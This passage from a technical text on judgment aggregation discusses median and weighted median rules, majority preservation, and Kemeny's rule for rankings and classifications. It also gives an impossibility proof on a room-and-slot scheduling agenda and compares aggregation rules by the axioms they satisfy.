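|---|---|---|
| Median | 4/3 | 1 |
| Squared margins | 4/9 | 1 |
| Double weight on p | 4/3 | 2 |

Both changed rules therefore accept p. If instead everyone rejects p, the majority verdicts are consistent and both rules follow them.

Both rules also preserve the other unanimous judgments. If the group accepts p, the only possible conflict within a town is between the same three verdicts, and both rules overrule the one with the smallest majority. That verdict could be unanimous only if all three were, but then everyone would reject p, and so would the group. If the group rejects p, it may have to overrule a majority against a conditional. That majority could be unanimous only if everyone accepted p, but then the group would accept p too.

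Nehring and Pivato describe the median rule as separable in two ways, because its total is a sum over issues and also a sum over voters. The rule with squared margins has only the first property, and plurality has only the second. A rule with both properties and equal weights can only count disagreements one by one, which is why four disagreements about towns outweigh three about the flood.

### Rankings and classifications

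The conflict disappears for rankings. Their agenda is thick, but Kemeny's rule, the median rule for rankings, never reverses a unanimous preference. One rule can therefore satisfy all four axioms as well as majority preservation and the stronger majoritarian axiom.

The same is true of another thick agenda that Nehring and Pivato discuss, in which each voter sorts objects into groups. Each issue is whether two particular objects belong together. If x belongs with y and y with z, then x must belong with z.

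- Suppose every voter puts x and y together, but a proposed outcome separates them. Every voter treats the two alike with respect to every other object. Whichever of their two groups suits one of them better therefore suits the other equally well. Moving both into that group loses no support on the other pairs and gains the unanimous judgment.
- Suppose every voter separates x and y, but a proposed outcome puts them together. No voter can place a third object with both of them, so its margins for belonging with x and with y add up to zero or less. Over the whole group, then, at least one of x and y has a total margin of zero or less for staying with the other members. Taking that object out increases the outcome's support.

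In both cases the proposed outcome does not have the greatest support, so the median rule does not return it. With the conditional agenda, there is no similar way to restore p without overruling a majority in every town.

### Majority preservation alone

The impossibility for the conditional agenda depends on ensemble supermajority efficiency, which counts all issues equally. If a group requires only majority preservation, which is weaker, it can also satisfy the four axioms on this agenda by using the median rule with double weight on p. With k towns, any weight above k/3 on p is enough.

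The extra weight works because p has a special role, so this solution is not available on an agenda where every issue has the same role. Suppose a community center has six rooms and six time slots, which makes 36 possible sessions. Each room must stay closed in at least one slot for cleaning, and in each slot at least one room must stay closed as a spare. For each session, a committee decides whether to open the room.

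For any session p, suppose five committee members all want p open. Each also wants four of the five other sessions in p's room and four of the five other sessions in p's slot, and no two members leave out the same session. Nobody wants a session that is in neither p's room nor p's slot.

| Sessions | Support | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| p | 5 | 5 |
| The 10 others in the same room or slot | 4 | 3 |
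| The remaining 25 | 0 | −5 |

If the committee opens p, it must close another session in the same room and another in the same slot, which overrules a total margin of 6. Closing p overrules a margin of only 5, so the median rule closes p even though everyone wants it open. Unequal weights cannot prevent this for every choice of p. If p is the session with the lowest weight w, closing it overrules a weighted margin of 5w, while opening it overrules at least 6w.

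More generally, no rule on this agenda that treats all voters alike, all rooms alike and all slots alike can satisfy majority preservation, reinforcement and weak unanimity together. The proof has three steps.

1. *Only the margins matter.* If every issue is tied, majority preservation requires the rule to return every feasible set, so by reinforcement adding such a profile to another changes nothing. Let P and P′ have the same margins, and let Q have the opposite ones. Then P + Q and P′ + Q are tied on every issue, so F(P) = F(P + P′ + Q) = F(P′).

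2. *Each output follows the majority wherever it can do so by changing one issue.* Suppose two feasible sets differ on a single issue. If a majority favors one of them on that issue, the other is not an output. If the issue is tied, either both are outputs or neither is. The construction that gave the Condorcet condition for neighbors in a ranking also proves this.

3. *Three groups together have the committee's margins.* The first group has a margin of 10 for each of the six sessions in p's room and is tied on everything else. The second has the same margins for the six sessions in p's slot. The third is tied on p, has a margin of 2 for each of the ten other sessions in that room or slot, and has a margin of −20 on the remaining 25. The totals are 20 for p, 12 for the ten sessions and −20 for the rest, exactly as in four copies of the committee.

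Let L be the judgment set that opens those ten sessions and closes everything else, including p. In the third group, majority preservation makes L the only output, because opening p as well would fill the room.

L is also an output for the first group. By step 2, closing all the tied sessions in any output gives another output. This new output closes exactly one session in p's room, because otherwise it could open another session with majority support. The rule treats the slots alike, so there is an output of this kind for each of the six sessions, including one that closes p. Opening the tied sessions in p's slot turns this output into L. The same argument applies to the second group.

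By reinforcement, L is the only output for the three groups together. By homogeneity and step 1, L is also the only output for the committee, so the rule closes a session that all five members want open.

The required profiles exist because every session can have any level of support up to five sixths, independently of the others. Suppose we divide the voters into six equal groups and the grid of sessions into six diagonals, each with one session in every room and every slot. If each group rejects a different diagonal, its members can accept or reject the other sessions freely.

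Rankings are also highly symmetric, yet the same requirements are compatible for them, so symmetry alone does not cause the conflict. This proof also does not settle what happens if the rule may treat rooms or slots unequally. Weighted median rules still fail, but other unequal rules, which neither argument covers, may satisfy both majority preservation and reinforcement.

### Ranking the rules by their axioms

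Lang and colleagues compare the rules using the six properties in the table. One rule *dominates* another if it satisfies every property that the other does and at least one more. The ranked agenda and leximax rules dominate the Condorcet admissible, Slater, Young and minimal profile change rules. The median rule dominates the Slater and minimal profile change rules and the three rules that do not preserve majorities. Only the median, ranked agenda and leximax rules are undominated. Lang and colleagues expected the median rule to do well because it generalizes Kemeny's rule, and were more surprised by the other two. The correction to the geodesic rule's entry for monotonicity does not affect this result.

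Plurality is also undominated. It satisfies five of the six properties, failing only majority preservation. The ranked agenda and leximax rules also satisfy five, and the median rule satisfies four. If majority preservation were left out, plurality would dominate all ten other rules.

The rule that always returns every feasible judgment set is even less useful, since it never decides anything, but it satisfies weak unanimity, monotonicity, homogeneity and reinforcement. That is as many properties as the median rule has. It would have been undominated in the original comparison, because none of the ten rules combines weak unanimity with reinforcement.

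Lang and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of properties is somewhat arbitrary, since they could have considered many others. The choice affects even the comparison between the ranked agenda rule and leximax, which they regard as closely related. The ranked agenda rule dominates leximax if we add continuity to the list, but leximax dominates if we add supermajority efficiency instead.

The agenda also matters, because a "no" in the table may come from an agenda that a particular group will never use. On rankings, Kemeny's rule has all six properties and dominates every other rule in the table except the geodesic rule, which is identical to it on rankings. These properties therefore give a group that only combines rankings no reason to choose the ranked agenda rule.

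Counting the axioms a rule satisfies also doesn't show how badly it fails the others or how little it takes to satisfy one. The median rule fails unanimity because enough small majorities can outweigh a judgment that everyone shares. Plurality satisfies unanimity, but in one profile it rejects a proposition that 1,024 of 1,026 voters accept, while the median rule accepts it.
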